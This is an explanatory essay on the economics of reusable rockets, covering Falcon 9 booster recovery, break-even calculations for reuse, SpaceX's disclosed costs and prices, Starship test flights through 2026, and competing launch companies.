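While SpaceX was undercutting ULA with rockets that flew only once, its engineers were trying to recover the boosters. The booster carries nine of the Falcon 9's ten engines and is the most expensive part of the rocket. It is also much easier to recover than a Shuttle orbiter, because it separates at a little over 2 km/s on a typical flight. At that speed each kilogram has about a twelfth of the kinetic energy it would have in orbit.

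### How a booster returns

The booster shuts down its engines about two and a half minutes after liftoff, some 65 to 70 km up. Mechanical pushers separate the two stages, and the upper stage lights its engine and continues to orbit. Small nitrogen thrusters then turn the booster around so that its engines point in the direction of travel.

To return to a pad near the launch site, the booster relights three engines and reverses its sideways motion. If the payload was heavy, the booster usually skips this burn and coasts along an arc to a ship, often more than 600 km out at sea. Four lattice-shaped panels called grid fins unfold near the top of the booster and steer it as the air thickens.

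Before it reaches the densest air, the booster fires three engines again for 20 to 30 seconds. This entry burn slows the booster and keeps the worst of the heat away from the engines. Air resistance does most of the remaining braking. For the last half minute the booster usually fires only its centre engine, and four legs unfold just before touchdown. Even at its lowest setting, one Merlin produces more thrust than the nearly empty booster weighs, so the booster cannot hover and has to reach zero speed just as it reaches the deck. The whole trip takes eight to nine minutes.

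SpaceX practised with short hops of a test rocket in Texas, but it learned most from flights that customers had already paid for. In September 2013 it relit a booster's engines over the ocean, and the booster spun so fast that its propellant sloshed away from the outlets. In 2014 two boosters slowed down properly, then toppled into the sea. In January 2015 another hit the landing ship after its grid fins ran out of hydraulic fluid, and in April a sticking valve made the next one tip over. A booster landed at Cape Canaveral on 21 December 2015, and another landed on a ship in April 2016.

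None of these crashes harmed a customer's mission, because the upper stage was already on its way to orbit. SpaceX lost only boosters that any other company would have thrown away. The DC-X project, by contrast, ended with its first crash because NASA had only one vehicle and no other use for it.

### What landing costs in payload

The rocket equation gives a rough estimate of how much the landing propellant, legs and fins reduce the payload. This example uses round numbers close to those of a Falcon 9, with a liftoff mass of 550 tonnes, an empty booster of 22 tonnes, and an upper stage that weighs 4 tonnes empty and holds 107 tonnes of propellant. It assumes exhaust speeds of 3.0 km/s for the booster and 3.4 km/s for the upper stage, and a payload of 22.8 tonnes when SpaceX discards the booster.

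If landing propellant and equipment add 30 tonnes to the booster's mass at separation, the rocket can carry only about 18.5 tonnes of payload to the same final speed. That is a loss of 19 percent, close to the 23 percent implied by the 17.6-tonne Starlink flight. Returning the booster to shore takes more propellant and reduces the payload further, so SpaceX lands boosters on ships when launching its heaviest loads.

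In this example, every seven kilograms added to the booster reduced the payload by about one kilogram. On the upper stage, each kilogram of landing equipment reduces the payload by a full kilogram, because that stage goes to orbit. It also returns at orbital speed, so it needs a heat shield. According to *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), SpaceX had concluded by late 2014 that the extra mass was prohibitive, and it indefinitely suspended plans to recover the Falcon's upper stage. SpaceX still builds a new upper stage for every Falcon launch.

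### From two flights to more than thirty

SpaceX first launched a used booster in March 2017, almost a year after that booster's first flight. The early boosters needed months of work between flights, and most flew no more than twice.

Several design changes made reuse routine. The version that first landed in 2015 had more powerful engines and used colder, denser propellant, so its tanks held more. These changes made up for much of the payload lost to landing. In 2017 SpaceX began replacing the aluminium grid fins, which heat damaged, with titanium ones. The Block 5 version of May 2018 had better heat protection around the engines, legs that crews could fold up without removing them, and an engine mount that was bolted instead of welded. SpaceX also redesigned the turbine wheels in the engines' pumps, which had cracked in earlier versions. It aimed for each booster to fly ten times with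 little more than inspections, and many more times with occasional overhauls.

After a ship brings a booster into port, technicians fold its legs and take it to a hangar. They inspect the engines, tanks and heat protection, and replace worn parts without taking the whole vehicle apart. In March 2025 SpaceX launched the same booster twice in about nine days, compared with a record of 54 days between flights of the same Shuttle orbiter.

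SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that, by the end of March 2026, the company had used boosters from earlier flights on over 540 of its roughly 650 launches and had reflown one booster 34 times. In 2025 it launched 165 Falcon 9s, 157 of them with used boosters, so it needed only eight new ones, or about one for every 21 launches.

### When reuse pays

Reuse saves the cost of a new booster but adds the cost of refurbishment and reduces the payload. It lowers the cost per kilogram if

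$$\frac{B/N + R + U + O}{1-p} < B + U + O$$

where $B$ is the cost of building a booster, $N$ is the number of times it flies, $R$ is the cost of recovery and refurbishment per flight, $U$ is the upper stage, $O$ is launch operations and $p$ is the share of payload lost. The right-hand side is the cost of a flight that discards the booster. The left-hand side is the cost of a reusable flight, divided by the fraction of the payload it can still carry.

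Suppose a booster costs $30 million, refurbishment $3 million, an upper stage $10 million and operations $10 million, and landing the booster reduces the payload by 30 percent. An expendable flight then costs $50 million.

| Flights per booster | Cost per flight | Cost of lifting a full expendable load | Compared with expendable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $53.0 million | $75.7 million | 51% higher |
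| 2 | $38.0 million | $54.3 million | 9% higher |
| 3 | $33.0 million | $47.1 million | 6% lower |
| 10 | $26.0 million | $37.1 million | 26% lower |
| 20 | $24.5 million | $35.0 million | 30% lower |
| 30 | $24.0 million | $34.3 million | 31% lower |

Reuse breaks even on the third flight, and most of the benefit comes by the tenth. Even a booster that lasted forever would cut the launch cost per kilogram by only 34 percent, because every flight still needs an upper stage and a launch crew.

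These costs are illustrative, but some evidence supports the $30 million figure for a booster. In March 2025 a booster landed on a ship, caught fire and fell over. SpaceX's accounts for that quarter include a $24 million write-off for a "post-landing anomaly". If that amount was the book value of a booster that had already flown several times, a new one probably costs somewhat more.

Some early forecasts of the savings were far too high. In December 2015, Fortune suggested that a reusable first stage could cut the cost of a launch from $60–70 million to $6–8 million. *What can Space Resources do for Astronomy and Planetary Science?* (2016) called tenfold reductions conceivable because fuel is only about half a percent of the cost, though it expected the first reused rocket to save 30 to 50 percent. A tenfold reduction is impossible in the example, since the upper stage and operations alone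 cost $20 million. Elvis (2016), in *The Crisis in Astrophysics and Planetary Science*, expected reuse only to halve the cost per kilogram. Air & Space Magazine's *Lowering the Cost of Human Spaceflight* warned that nobody would know the savings until reusable rockets had flown several dozen times.

Halving the cost is plausible for a customer who doesn't need the rocket's full capacity. If a satellite is light enough to fly on a Falcon 9 that lands, its owner loses nothing from the reduced payload, so $p$ is effectively zero. The cost of launching it falls 52 percent after 30 flights, from $50 million to $24 million. The full penalty matters for Starlink, because SpaceX can always fill spare capacity with more satellites.

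### Ten flights or two

In 2020 Musk said that reuse roughly broke even at two flights and was clearly ahead at three. Tory Bruno of ULA put the figure at about ten flights, averaged over a whole fleet, and said that nobody had come close. Solving the formula for the number of flights needed to break even shows how both men could believe their figures:

$$N^* = \frac{B}{(1-p)(B+U+O) - (R+U+O)}$$

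The denominator is the difference between two similar amounts, so small changes in the assumptions have a large effect. With the 23 percent payload penalty of the heavy Starlink flight and the other costs unchanged, the break-even point is 1.9 flights, so reuse pays from the second flight. If landing takes 40 percent of the payload, reuse breaks even at exactly ten flights when refurbishment costs $7 million, and never when it costs $10 million.

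Bruno's test is also harder to meet because a fleet average includes boosters that crash early. About 85 percent of SpaceX's landing attempts had succeeded by July 2019, according to the count in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*. If 15 percent of boosters were lost on each flight, the average booster would make fewer than seven flights, however durable it was, which is well short of the target of ten. SpaceX later met the target by crashing far fewer boosters.

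ULA's rockets were also poorly suited to landing. The Atlas V's booster burns for about four minutes and is moving much faster at separation than a Falcon 9's, so it would need more propellant or heat protection to survive the return. Its single large engine cannot throttle down far enough to set a nearly empty stage on the ground. SpaceX had chosen nine small engines to make the rocket cheap to build, which also gave it an engine small enough for landing.

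Flight rate was probably the biggest difference. In the formula, the cost of a booster is fixed, but each booster costs more when a factory builds fewer of them. Suppose a factory costs $150 million a year to keep open and spends another $15 million on each booster. If it builds ten a year, each costs $30 million, as in the example. If the company still launches ten times a year but uses each booster ten times, it needs only one new booster a year, which costs $165 million. The cost of lifting a full load then rises to $56 million, more than with expendable rockets.

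At 100 launches a year, the same company would still need ten new boosters, and reuse would save the full 26 percent. A company with few launches could shrink its factory or give it other work. SpaceX could give its factory other work fairly easily, because workers no longer needed for boosters could make the similar upper stages.

The cost of developing reuse, which Musk put at about $1 billion in 2017, adds to the problem. If reuse saves $26 million a flight, a company needs about 38 flights to earn that back. SpaceX made that many in less than three months of 2025. ULA would have needed about three years, even at the pace of its busiest period. According to Morris, ULA announced its own plan for reuse in 2015, but Bruno was playing down the likely savings by 2017. His scepticism was reasonable for a company with ULA's flight rate and rockets.

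### Starlink as a customer

Outside customers did not buy enough launches to make full use of reusable boosters. SpaceX launched 21 times in 2018 but only 13 times in 2019, after working through many of its delayed orders. In May 2019 it launched the first large batch of satellites for its own network, Starlink, which soon accounted for more of its launches than any outside customer.

The launch totals in the 2026 prospectus show how much this mattered. Nearly all of SpaceX's own payloads are Starlink satellites.

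| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon launches | 96 | 134 | 165 |
| – for customers | 33 | 45 | 43 |
| – for SpaceX itself | 63 | 89 | 122 |
| Mass to orbit, tonnes | 1,210 | 1,699 | 2,213 |
| – for customers | 205 | 282 | 312 |
| – for SpaceX itself | 1,005 | 1,418 | 1,901 |

The number of Falcon launches per year rose by 69 between 2023 and 2025, and 59 of the additional launches carried SpaceX's own payloads. Launches for customers made up about a quarter of the Falcon total in 2025 but only 14 percent of the mass. They carried an average of about 7 tonnes, compared with nearly 16 tonnes on SpaceX's own flights.

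Launching more often makes each flight cheaper, even if each booster lasts no longer. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) includes in the cost of a flight the yearly cost of fixed infrastructure divided by the number of flights that year, a term the break-even formula omits. In the earlier example, suppose $8 million of the $10 million for operations is each flight's share of fixed costs at 40 launches a year. At 165 launches a year, that share falls to about $2 million. With 20 flights per booster, the total cost of a flight drops from $24.5 million to about $18 million, not far above the $15 million that Musk gave as the marginal cost.

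Starlink also needed cheap launches to exist. Its 122 launches in 2025 would have cost $8.5 billion at the list price of about $70 million each, three quarters of the $11.4 billion in revenue that SpaceX's satellite internet business earned that year. An independent company paying the list price would have struggled to build the same network. SpaceX paid only what it cost to carry out the launches, and the business reported an operating profit of $4.4 billion.

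Beal and Kistler had also counted on large satellite networks to fill their rockets, but the companies that owned those networks ran out of money. SpaceX built its own network, Starlink, so it didn't depend on another company's plans, but it risked losing money on both the rocket and the network at once. Cheaper launches reduced the cost of building Starlink, and Starlink gave work to reusable boosters that would otherwise have spent much of their time on the ground. It therefore makes little sense to credit the whole saving to reuse alone.

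### What the prospectus reveals about cost

SpaceX's "Space" segment includes launches, the Dragon capsule and Starship, its next rocket, which is fully reusable. In 2025 the segment had revenue of $4,086 million and an operating loss of $657 million. It spent $3,004 million on research and development for Starship, up from $1,835 million in 2024. Without that spending, it would have made an operating profit of about $2.3 billion.

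Subtracting Starship spending from the segment's total costs leaves about $1.74 billion, or $40 million for each of the 43 customer launches, compared with revenue of $95 million per launch. Both per-launch figures include Dragon capsules and development work for the government, so neither is the cost or price of a Falcon 9 launch alone. SpaceX attributes 63 percent of the revenue, or about $2.57 billion, to launch services. That would be $60 million per launch if it covered all 43 launches, or $68 million, close to the list price, if it excluded the five NASA crew and cargo missions.

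These figures leave out SpaceX's launches of its own satellites. The company adds the cost of those launches to the value of the satellites and depreciates it over their years in service. This is normal accounting for a company's own equipment, but it keeps the cost of 122 launches in 2025 out of the launch business's operating loss.

The satellite business's capital spending gives a rough idea of what those flights cost. It was $4,178 million in 2025, or $34 million per Starlink launch, and it also covered satellites and ground equipment. If that figure includes the capitalised launch costs, SpaceX must spend well under $34 million in cash on a typical Starlink flight. This cash cost would exclude the boosters, which SpaceX paid for earlier and writes off gradually.

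The segment results do not give separate costs for building, refurbishing and relaunching a booster. They also do not show how SpaceX divides shared costs, such as launch pads and engineers, between customer flights and its own. If SpaceX assigns most of these costs to Starlink because Starlink flies most often, the $40 million per customer launch could understate what a launch would cost a business without Starlink. The prospectus summary puts the current cost of a launch only "in the tens of millions", which would fit almost any estimate in this section.

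### What customers paid

The list price of a Falcon 9 has risen since 2010. The table converts the advertised prices to 2026 dollars using US consumer prices.

| Year | List price | In 2026 dollars, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $49.9–56 million | $76–85 million |
| 2012, for 2013 missions | $54–59.5 million | $78–86 million |
| 2014 | $61.2 million | $85 million |
| 2016 | $62 million | $85 million |
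| 2022 | $67 million | $76 million |
| 2024 | $69.75 million | $73 million |
| 2026 | $74 million | $74 million |

After inflation, the Falcon 9's list price has fallen about 13 percent since 2016, the year before SpaceX first reused a booster. It is now just below the 2010 range. The rocket can carry much more than it could in 2010, so the price per kilogram has fallen further for customers who use the extra capacity. A customer whose satellite would have fitted on the first Falcon 9 pays almost as much as before. SpaceX once offered flights on reused boosters for $50 million, $12 million below the list price. Nearly every mission now uses a reused booster, and the standard price includes no such discount.

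SpaceX had little reason to charge less. Its American rival, ULA, was more expensive even after cutting its prices, and the number of customer launches barely changed between 2024 and 2025. Halving launch prices would have cut SpaceX's 2025 revenue by about $1.3 billion unless customers had bought many more launches. By keeping its prices up, SpaceX could spend that money on Starlink and Starship, so the savings from reuse went mainly to its own projects.

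NASA did not see falling prices either. Kim (2024), in *Counting Stars and Costs*, distinguishes the government's initial saving from switching from the Shuttle to commercial launches from any further savings that competition should have brought. Earlier research had confirmed the initial saving, but most researchers had only advertised prices to test for further savings. Kim, a NASA analyst, used the agency's internal spending records.

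Kim's study, published in 2025, covered 88 uncrewed missions launched between 1996 and 2024, according to Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025). Kim adjusted each mission's launch cost for inflation and divided it by the mass launched. The cost per kilogram rose by an average of 2.82 percent a year, which would more than double it over 28 years. Kim also tested whether the trend changed after a new provider entered the market in 2016, and found no statistically significant difference. The part of the cost that NASA paid directly to launch companies rose even faster, by 4 percent a year, so NASA's own overheads do not explain the increase.

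Kim suggests that launch companies may have faced higher costs or kept their savings as profit. Only four American launch companies were active in 2024, and NASA cannot easily postpone a science mission just because the price is too high, so companies can charge NASA more than other customers. As with the military's GPS launches, part of the price may also pay for extra checks and paperwork.

NASA paid a median of $120,000 per kilogram in 2023 dollars, nearly 30 times the list price per kilogram of a fully loaded Falcon 9. Much of that gap comes from dividing the price of a whole rocket by the weight of a light spacecraft. A one-tonne telescope on a $100 million rocket costs $100,000 per kilogram to launch, even if the rocket could have carried ten times as much. NASA's cost per kilogram would rise if its spacecraft became lighter relative to their rockets, even if launch prices stayed the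 same, so the study does not show that rockets became more expensive to fly.

Kim's models were also meant to account for differences between missions, including the rocket, destination and acceptable risk. If they held the type of rocket constant, they would miss any saving from switching to a cheaper one. With only about three missions a year in the data, a moderate change after 2016 could also be too small to detect. The results are good evidence that NASA did not receive the large savings it might have expected from advertised prices, but weaker evidence that its prices would have risen just as fast without SpaceX.

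The cost of cargo flights to the space station, by contrast, fell by 1.9 percent a year between 2012 and 2022, or about 17 percent in total. Kim attributes this to routine missions with standardised payloads, and recommends that NASA consider buying science launches in bulk, as the military does, instead of one at a time.

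## Starship and rival reusable rockets, 2019 to 2026

SpaceX put much of the money it made on the Falcon 9 into Starship, a rocket designed so that both stages can be reused. Every Falcon 9 flight still uses up an upper stage, and Starship is meant to remove that cost too.

### What full reuse adds

An upper stage is harder to recover than a booster because it returns at orbital speed and has to shed nearly all of its kinetic energy as heat. For Starship, that speed is about 28,000 km/h, according to Techno-Science's *Historic* (2026).

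Weight also matters more, because every kilogram added to an upper stage reduces the payload by a kilogram. An upper stage designed to weigh 130 tonnes empty and carry 100 tonnes would lose 13 tonnes of payload if its structure and heat shield turned out 10 percent heavier than planned. A landing burn that changes the speed by 250 m/s takes about 10 tonnes of propellant, which the rocket must first carry to orbit.

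Larger stages are easier to recover. Doubling every dimension of a stage multiplies its volume by eight but its surface area by only four, so a heat shield of the same thickness takes up half as large a share of the weight. This helps explain why SpaceX gave up on recovering the Falcon's small upper stage and instead built Starship, which is 124 metres tall and has 33 engines on its booster.

### How Starship is supposed to come back

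SpaceX first planned to build Starship from carbon fibre, then switched to stainless steel in late 2018. Musk told Popular Mechanics that carbon fibre cost $135 a kilogram and steel $3. Steel is heavy, but it stays strong at temperatures that would weaken aluminium, so the stage can use a thinner heat shield. Both stages burn methane and liquid oxygen in versions of the same engine, the Raptor. Methane leaves less soot than kerosene, so the engines should need less cleaning between flights.

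About 18,000 ceramic tiles cover the side of the upper stage that faces the heat. Most are identical hexagons, so technicians can replace them from stock, unlike the Shuttle's individually shaped tiles. Starship's tiles have been difficult to keep attached. UA.News' *Starship launches 26 Starlink V3 satellites into orbit*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, describes extra fasteners in the areas most likely to lose tiles, and curved tiles that reduce heating in the gaps between tiles.

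The upper stage falls belly first and steers with four flaps, so air resistance does most of the braking. Near the ground it relights its engines, swings upright and slows down, and two mechanical arms on the launch tower close around it. The booster returns to the tower in a similar way but doesn't fall belly first. Catching the stages saves the weight of landing legs and leaves the stages next to the pad, ready for inspection. But the booster always has to fly back to the launch site, which takes more propellant than landing on a ship, and a bad catch could wreck the pad.

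### Fifteen test flights

On 28 September 2019, Musk said that Starship could reach orbit within six months. It took seven years, reaching orbit on 28 September 2026.

| Flight | Date | Upper stage | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | April 2023 – March 2024 | Lost each time | Lost each time |
| 4 | June 2024 | Controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown |
| 5–6 | October – November 2024 | Controlled splashdowns | Caught on Flight 5, diverted to the sea on Flight 6 |
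| 7–9 | January – May 2025 | Lost each time | Caught on Flights 7 and 8; a reused booster broke up on Flight 9 |
| 10–11 | August – October 2025 | Released dummy satellites, controlled splashdowns | Splashdowns; Flight 11 used a recovered booster |
| 12–13 | May – July 2026 | First flights of version 3, controlled splashdowns | Hit the sea hard both times |
| 14 | 28 September 2026 | First orbit, 26 satellites, splashdown | Not recovered |
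| 15 | 13–14 November 2026 | 26 satellites, caught at the tower | Diverted and destroyed |

SpaceX caught a Super Heavy booster on its first attempt, in October 2024 (The Spokesman-Review, *SpaceX makes ‘absolutely insane’ catch of Starship’s massive Super Heavy booster*). The upper stage then failed three times in a row. FLYING's *SpaceX Starship reaches orbit but misses key targets* (2025) attributes the failures to vibration on Flight 7, a probable hardware fault that let propellants mix on Flight 8, and leaks on Flight 9. Flight 9 was suborbital, despite the article's title.

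Unlike the Falcon 9's early landing crashes, Starship's failures have affected people outside SpaceX. After the upper stage broke up on Flight 8, air traffic controllers diverted 28 aircraft and held another 40 in the air.

SpaceX developed the third version of Starship partly because the first could not lift enough. Musk said in April 2024 that the first version could put only 40 to 50 tonnes into orbit, about half of what SpaceX had planned. Version 3 has more powerful engines. KIOS's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026) reports that it also has fewer but larger grid fins, docking equipment, and a booster fuel line as big as a Falcon 9 first stage.

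The new booster has been the weaker half of the vehicle. Four of its engines failed to relight on the way down in May 2026 and five in July, according to The Tribune's *SpaceX launches 13th Starship test, briefly deploys first upgraded Starlinks*. SpaceX first tried to catch one of these new boosters in November. Its burn back towards land ended early after a low-fuel alarm, and its computer sent it out to sea, according to IBTimes UK's *'Holy Grail of Spaceflight'*. SpaceX has caught three boosters and reused two, but all were older versions.

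In its June 2026 prospectus, SpaceX expected Starship to start delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of the year, and it did. The first orbital flight came after thirteen suborbital tests, according to Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth* (2026). An upper-stage engine shut down during the climb, and SpaceX cut the mission from ten hours to three as a precaution, according to TelecomTV's *SpaceX deploys V3 Starlink satellites as Starship reaches orbit*. All 26 Starlink satellites still reached orbit.

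*Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time* gives the mass of each satellite as roughly 2,000 kg, so together they weighed about 52 tonnes. That is three times the heaviest Falcon 9 load mentioned earlier, but Starship carried fewer than half of the 60 satellites that SpaceX wants it to carry.

Six weeks later, the upper stage of Flight 15 circled the Earth 14 times and returned to the tower in Texas. *Relive Starship’s historic Flight 15 with our best photos from launch* describes three checkpoints at which SpaceX could have sent it into the ocean instead.

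This was impressive flying, but the Shuttle's orbiters also came back from orbit, and they were expensive because of the work needed to prepare them to fly again. No Starship upper stage has flown twice, so nobody outside SpaceX can yet say how much work one needs between flights. TuttoTech's *Starship Flight 16 potrebbe arrivare il 16 dicembre* (2026) cites an air-traffic notice that puts the next Starship flight on 16 December at the earliest, a date SpaceX had not confirmed.

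### Targets, estimates and costs

Musk has set targets for launch costs since before SpaceX reached orbit. The table compares them with the results and includes a 2016 forecast that launch would cost $10 a pound by 2025.

| Year | Target or forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $500 a pound or less, about $1,900 per kg in today's money | Falcon 9 list price of about $4,200 per kg in 2026 |
| 2011 | Falcon Heavy at about $1,000 a pound, or $2,200 per kg | About $2,350 per kg in 2018, with a full load and every booster discarded |
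| 2016 | $10 a pound by 2025, or $22 per kg | Average of $3,868 per kg across all rockets in 2025 |
| 2019 | Starship at $2 million a flight, or $20 per kg with 100 tonnes | No published cost per flight |
| 2022 | Starship under $10 million a flight within two or three years | No Starship had reached orbit by then |

The forecast for 2025 was wrong by a factor of about 175. Musk's early targets were much closer. SpaceX has probably met the one from 2004 in what a launch costs the company, though not in what it charges customers. A frequently flown Falcon 9 carrying 17.6 tonnes costs SpaceX about $1,000 per kilogram, based on the earlier estimate of $18 million per launch. The Falcon Heavy, which is three Falcon 9 boosters side by side under one upper stage, would come close to its target if it carried 60 tonnes to low orbit, but no customer has ever had that much to send there.

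There is little evidence on Starship's cost. The newsletter Payload estimated in 2024 that a complete vehicle cost about $90 million to build. Voyager Technologies, which plans to launch a space station on Starship, has disclosed a launch price of $90 million, or $900 per kilogram if the rocket can carry 100 tonnes. Neither figure is a measured cost, and SpaceX's $3.0 billion of development spending in 2025 is almost no help in estimating the cost of a routine flight.

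Those figures do allow a rough test of the targets. If $B$ and $S$ are the costs of building the booster and the upper stage, $N_B$ and $N_S$ the number of times each flies, $R$ the refurbishment per flight, $O$ operations including propellant, and $m$ the payload, then

$$c = \frac{B/N_B + S/N_S + R + O}{m}$$

Suppose a booster costs $60 million and an upper stage $30 million.

| Case | Refurbishment | Operations | Payload | Cost per kg |
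|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing recovered, load as on Flight 14 | – | $10 million | 52 tonnes | $1,920 |
| Booster flies 20 times, upper stage once | $3 million | $10 million | 100 tonnes | $460 |
| Both fly 20 times | $8 million | $10 million | 100 tonnes | $225 |
| Both fly 100 times | $1 million | $3 million | 100 tonnes | $49 |

If SpaceX discarded Starship after one flight carrying 52 tonnes, the rocket would cost the company nearly twice as much per kilogram as the Falcon 9. If each stage flew 20 times, it would cost less than a quarter as much. Refurbishment and operations would make up four fifths of that cost, so making the stages last longer would hardly lower it further. The cost could fall to $50 per kilogram only if SpaceX needed far fewer people for each flight.

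Musk's figure of $2 million a flight is even harder to reach. He put propellant at about $900,000 a flight, which leaves $1.1 million for everything else. Even if inspections, repairs and ground crews were free, a $90 million vehicle would have to fly more than 80 times to bring its construction cost per flight below $1.1 million.

Development spending adds to the cost of each flight. SpaceX has put at least $15 billion of its own money into Starship, according to Business Today's *SpaceX Starship's 15th test flight*. Its Texas site currently has permission for 25 launches a year. Spread over ten years of launches at that rate, the $15 billion would add $60 million to each flight, or $600 per kilogram with 100 tonnes on board. Reaching the low per-kilogram targets therefore depends on a flight rate that no rocket has come near.

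### Where the flights would come from

Musk predicted on an August 2026 earnings call that Starship would fly weekly sometime in the first half of 2027 and two or more times a week by the end of that year, according to Inquisitr's *SpaceX sends Starship into orbit but diverts its booster*. SpaceX has told the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American launches, that it expects to launch 10,000 times a year. It had flown Starship four times in 2026 by early December.

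His earlier forecasts are a reason to be cautious. In May 2025 he expected the next three flights to come three to four weeks apart, but the gaps were thirteen weeks, seven weeks and more than seven months. The regulator would also have to agree. Tesla Mag's *Starship vol 16* (2026) reports that the regulator has reviewed the environmental effects of up to 44 launches a year from Florida, but has not yet licensed any, and is studying up to 100 a year from Texas.

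Starlink could fill a good part of that capacity. Musk wants about 100,000 of the new satellites, which last around five years. At 60 per launch, replacing them would take about 330 flights a year, twice the Falcon 9's record. By SpaceX's own figures, the 26 satellites on Flight 15 added as much data capacity as ten Falcon 9 launches of the previous satellite model, more than their weight would suggest.

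That is still far short of 10,000 flights, and the rest of the demand is supposed to come from data centres in orbit. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, an AI company that Musk also controlled. SpaceX's prospectus proposes satellites full of AI chips, starting as early as 2028. They would fly in orbits with almost constant sunlight and would need neither land nor a connection to the electricity grid. SpaceX has spoken of a million of them. If each rocket carried 20 and each satellite lasted five years, replacing them would take 10,000 launches a year.

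Whether this makes sense depends heavily on launch cost. Musk has assumed that each tonne of satellite could power 100 kilowatts of computing, or 10 kg per kilowatt. On the ground, a kilowatt running for five years at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour uses about $3,100 of electricity. Launching 10 kg costs $42,000 at the Falcon 9's list price and about $10,000 at its estimated cost to SpaceX. Launch costs would have to fall to about $300 per kilogram before launching the satellite cost less than the electricity it replaced. In 2025, Google researchers arrived at a similar threshold of around $200 per kilogram.

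Even with cheap launch, orbital data centers might not save money. AI chips cost more than $20,000 per kilowatt, so if an extra 15 percent of them failed because no technician could reach them, the loss would cancel out the entire saving on electricity. The satellites also need large radiators because there is no air to carry heat away. The case for orbit would be stronger if companies could not get enough power on the ground at any reasonable price, since the comparison with ordinary electricity bills would then matter less.

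As with Starlink, SpaceX would be its own main customer, but its AI business loses money. SpaceX reports that this segment had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, more than the $4.4 billion its satellite internet business earned.

### The rivals

| Rocket | First reached orbit | First booster recovery | First booster reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 (SpaceX) | 2010 | December 2015 | March 2017 |
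| New Glenn (Blue Origin) | January 2025 | November 2025 | April 2026 |
| Zhuque-3 (LandSpace, China) | December 2025 | None by the end of 2025 | – |
| Long March 12A (China, state-owned) | December 2025 | None by the end of 2025 | – |
| Neutron (Rocket Lab) | Not yet flown | – | – |
| Ariane 6 (Europe) | July 2024 | Expendable | – |

In its prospectus, SpaceX claims that landing its first booster gave it a lead of at least ten years. This is almost exactly right for landing, since Blue Origin recovered a New Glenn booster nine years and eleven months later. Blue Origin flew that booster again nine years after SpaceX's first reuse, and by then SpaceX had flown one of its own boosters 34 times.

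Blue Origin took far longer than SpaceX to build a rocket that could reach orbit, even though it had enough money and time. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, started the company in 2000, two years before SpaceX was founded, and has paid for most of it himself. It landed a small suborbital rocket a month before the first Falcon 9 landing.

On the third flight of Blue Origin's New Glenn, the booster landed safely, but the upper stage left a customer's satellite in too low an orbit. On 28 May 2026 the next rocket exploded during an engine test and badly damaged the company's only launch pad. FOX 35 Orlando's *Blue Origin rebuilds tower at Cape Canaveral Space Force Base* (2026) reports that the company blamed a faulty oxygen valve. Reuters' *Blue Origin delays New Glenn rocket launch into January, sources say* (2026) reports that Blue Origin does not expect to launch again until January 2027.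 SpaceX lost a Falcon 9 and a pad in a similar explosion in September 2016, but it had another pad in California and was flying again in four and a half months.

Rocket Lab, which has launched small satellites since 2018, announced the larger Neutron in 2021 and hoped to fly it in 2024. The first launch has slipped to 2027, after a fuel tank ruptured in a pressure test and inspectors later found voids in the carbon fibre of another tank's dome (Wall, 2026, *Rocket Lab pushes 1st launch of next-gen Neutron rocket to 2027*). NASA's X-33 also had trouble with composite tanks, and SpaceX avoided the problem by using steel.

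Two Chinese rockets reached orbit in December 2025 but lost their boosters on the way down. In February 2026 the first stage of a third, the Long March 10, made a controlled splashdown on a suborbital test. China plans networks of thousands of satellites, so its launch companies could fly often enough to make reuse worthwhile.

Europe chose an expendable rocket because it did not expect to fly that often. Alain Charmeau, who then ran ArianeGroup, the maker of Ariane 6, told Der Spiegel in 2018 that with ten guaranteed launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, his factory would build one rocket a year. His concern was partly about jobs, but for ten launches a year he was also right about the cost, for the same reason as in the earlier example of a factory with too little work. European governments have since agreed to support Ariane 6 with up to €340 million a year.

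### How other start-ups fared

SpaceX is the best-known launch start-up because it succeeded, so it is a poor guide to how such companies usually do. The table covers 21 of the better-known companies founded since 2010 to build orbital rockets, as they stood at the end of 2025.

| Outcome | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Reached orbit and still in business | 6 | Firefly (United States); LandSpace, i-Space, Galactic Energy, Space Pioneer, Orienspace (China) |
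| Reached orbit, then stopped launching | 2 | Virgin Orbit, Astra (United States) |
| Tried to reach orbit and failed | 7 | ABL, Relativity (United States); Isar (Germany); Gilmour (Australia); Space One (Japan); Innospace (South Korea); OneSpace (China) |
| Never tried | 6 | Vector, Stoke (United States); RFA (Germany); PLD Space (Spain); Orbex (United Kingdom); Skyroot (India) |

Eight of the 21 companies had reached orbit, and none had recovered a booster from an orbital launch. Virgin Orbit and Vector went bankrupt, and ABL left the commercial launch market after one failed flight. Firefly ran out of money in 2017 and survived only because a new owner bought its assets. Some of the younger companies may still succeed. But a list of well-known companies leaves out most of the failures, since many projects closed before building anything worth reporting.

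Five of the six survivors that had reached orbit are Chinese. They sell mainly to a home market closed to American rockets, and they can use state launch sites, so their survival is weak evidence of how a newcomer would do against SpaceX.

Most of the Western companies began with small rockets, which are cheaper to develop but more expensive per kilogram launched. Rocket Lab, founded in 2006, has done best with this approach and charges roughly $25,000 per kilogram. SpaceX's shared flights cost $7,000 per kilogram, so small-rocket companies can only win customers who need their own orbit or launch date. These later companies had to compete with the Falcon 9, whereas SpaceX started when its American rivals charged far more than it planned to and NASA was looking for a new supplier.

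## Competing explanations of the stall and the fall

People who study launch costs disagree about how much SpaceX owed to its expensive rivals and how much to NASA's support, and about whether demand or technology mattered more than either.

| Explanation | Why costs stalled | What it predicts about the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Weak incentives | Suppliers gained little from cutting costs and had no serious rivals | Costs fall when a company that keeps its savings starts taking customers from the others |
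| Too little demand | There were too few payloads to repay a reusable rocket | Launches increase first, and costs fall afterwards |
| Immature technology | Engineers could not yet build a cheap rocket | Several companies succeed at about the same time, using something new |
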